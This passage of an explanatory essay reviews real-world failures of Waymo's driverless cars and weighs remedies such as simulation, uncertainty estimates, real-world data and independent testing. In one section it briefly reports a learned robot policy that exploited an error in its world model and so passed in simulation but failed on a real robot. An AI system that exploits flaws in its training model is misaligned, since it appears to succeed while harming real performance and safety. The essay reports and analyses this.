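At about 8.30 am on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries.

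Waymo says that its car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit a child near a Santa Monica elementary school, and that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). If both figures are right, the car's quick reaction cut the energy of the impact by more than four-fifths compared with that driver.

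In its opening document, the government's road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), says it will examine whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars around it. Even if a system detects a child as soon as she appears, it may have failed to allow for children it couldn't see.

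The speed limit where the collision happened was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended only about 40 feet before that point. When a car brakes steadily, the square of its speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph therefore takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. By this rough calculation, which is not a finding of either investigation, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped just short of the girl if it had braked equally hard from the same point.

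The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and neither agency's document mentions training data, so the incident is not evidence that the car's training data included too few children.

### Floods, hidden officers and a cat

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater on a Texas road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA (2026) records the resulting recall of 3,791 automated driving systems. According to the recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. The defect was therefore in how the car responded to floodwater it could detect, and better detection alone would not have fixed it.

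Another Waymo recall, in November, concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but the officer was then briefly hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that this recall and a second one, over closed motorway lanes, covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles.

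Something similar may have happened in October 2025, when a Waymo in San Francisco killed KitKat, a cat that lived at a corner shop. Waymo first said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away. Mission Local (2025) reports that surveillance video shows the cat under the car for about 25 seconds while a woman crouched by the front wheel, trying to coax it out. The car drove off within seconds of her stepping back.

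Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that the cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. She also said that autonomous vehicles have no memory, which is too sweeping because driving software commonly tracks objects from one moment to the next. The harder problem is how long to keep track of something that no sensor can detect. Cummings's explanation is plausible, but it is an expert's opinion, not the result of an investigation. A human driver might not have noticed the cat either, though the woman could have spoken to a human driver.

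These cases show that a system with a good overall record can still have particular weaknesses, some of which become apparent only on public roads. They don't establish that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The company says its cars cause far fewer injuries over comparable driving, and by February they had covered nearly 200 million miles without a driver.

### Which remedies work

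Training in varied simulations has the longest record of success. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate simple objects using only simulated images with random colours, textures and lighting. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. But, as with ProcTHOR's generated houses, a developer can vary 10,000 simulated kitchens without including a toddler in any of them.

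Waymo built the Waymo World Model mainly to generate rare events. It adapted Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to produce laser-sensor (lidar) readings as well as camera images. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and other traffic, or change what the simulated car does. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded. The published examples include a tornado, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex and a car driving the wrong way.

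Waymo's announcement doesn't report whether this has made the cars safer. It explains that Genie 3 learned from general video about things the fleet has never encountered. But ordinary video contains no lidar readings, so the model has to extrapolate an elephant's readings from those of other objects. These may well be accurate enough to test whether the car avoids a large obstacle. It is much harder to check whether a generated elephant reacts to headlights as a real one would, because that requires recordings of such encounters, which are too rare to collect.

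One of the published examples of a generated scene shows a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Two months later, a real Waymo car drove into a flood in Texas. Waymo hasn't said whether it used generated floods to train or test that car's software, so the accident doesn't prove that the generated floods failed. It does show that a company can be able to simulate a hazard and still have a car that responds to it incorrectly.

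Uncertainty estimates are meant to detect when a model faces situations unlike its training data. A common method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions disagree. MOReL, a 2020 method, ends the episode with a penalty when the disagreement is too large, so the policy learns to avoid those situations. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* credits MOReL with strong guarantees for the resulting policy's performance.

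Those guarantees depend on disagreement between the networks reliably indicating error, but networks that share a tokeniser and a dataset can all be wrong in the same way. If the tokeniser encodes the toddler's hand as a dishcloth, every network may confidently predict that the dishcloth will stay still.

Targeted real-world data fixed the humanoid robot's mistake. The researchers ran the policy that exploited the world model's error on the real robot, recorded the box failing to jump into its hand, and retrained the model on those recordings. The retrained model no longer made the error. *PlayWorld* recommends a less demanding precaution: checking the policy on a real robot during training and stopping when its real performance gets worse. Both methods require somebody to run a possibly faulty policy on a real robot, so they are more suitable for tasks like handling a box in a laboratory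 than for working near a child in a kitchen.

Independent real-world tests can reveal errors present in both the training and the developer's own tests. Zhang and colleagues want an independent party to choose the test conditions as well as run the test, because a developer could choose conditions that suit its system. They also say that no existing benchmark is good enough to justify approving a world model for safety-critical use, and that regulators should keep requiring field tests in the meantime.

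Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why software fixes need testing too. In late 2025, the company updated its software to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations that NHTSA is now reviewing happened after Waymo had said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it later made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

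Because some accidents are rare, recordings often don't include them and field tests take a long time to rule them out. To be 95% confident that a kitchen robot injures someone less than once in 10,000 hours, a tester would need about 30,000 hours without an injury. Staged tests are quicker for a known danger. If a tester moves a child-sized dummy towards the pan 300 times and the arm always stops in time, the failure rate under those conditions is probably below 1%.

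Separate safety controls are easier to test than a world model because they respond to only a few quantities. Engineers can try a brake triggered by a distance sensor at many speeds and angles without knowing what the world model learned. But such a control makes the robot less useful. An arm that stops whenever anyone comes within 77 centimetres can't hand a cup to a guest. The developer has to either make the arm slow enough to work at closer range or let the learned system decide when a person may come near, in which case safety again depends on whether that system can recognise a toddler.
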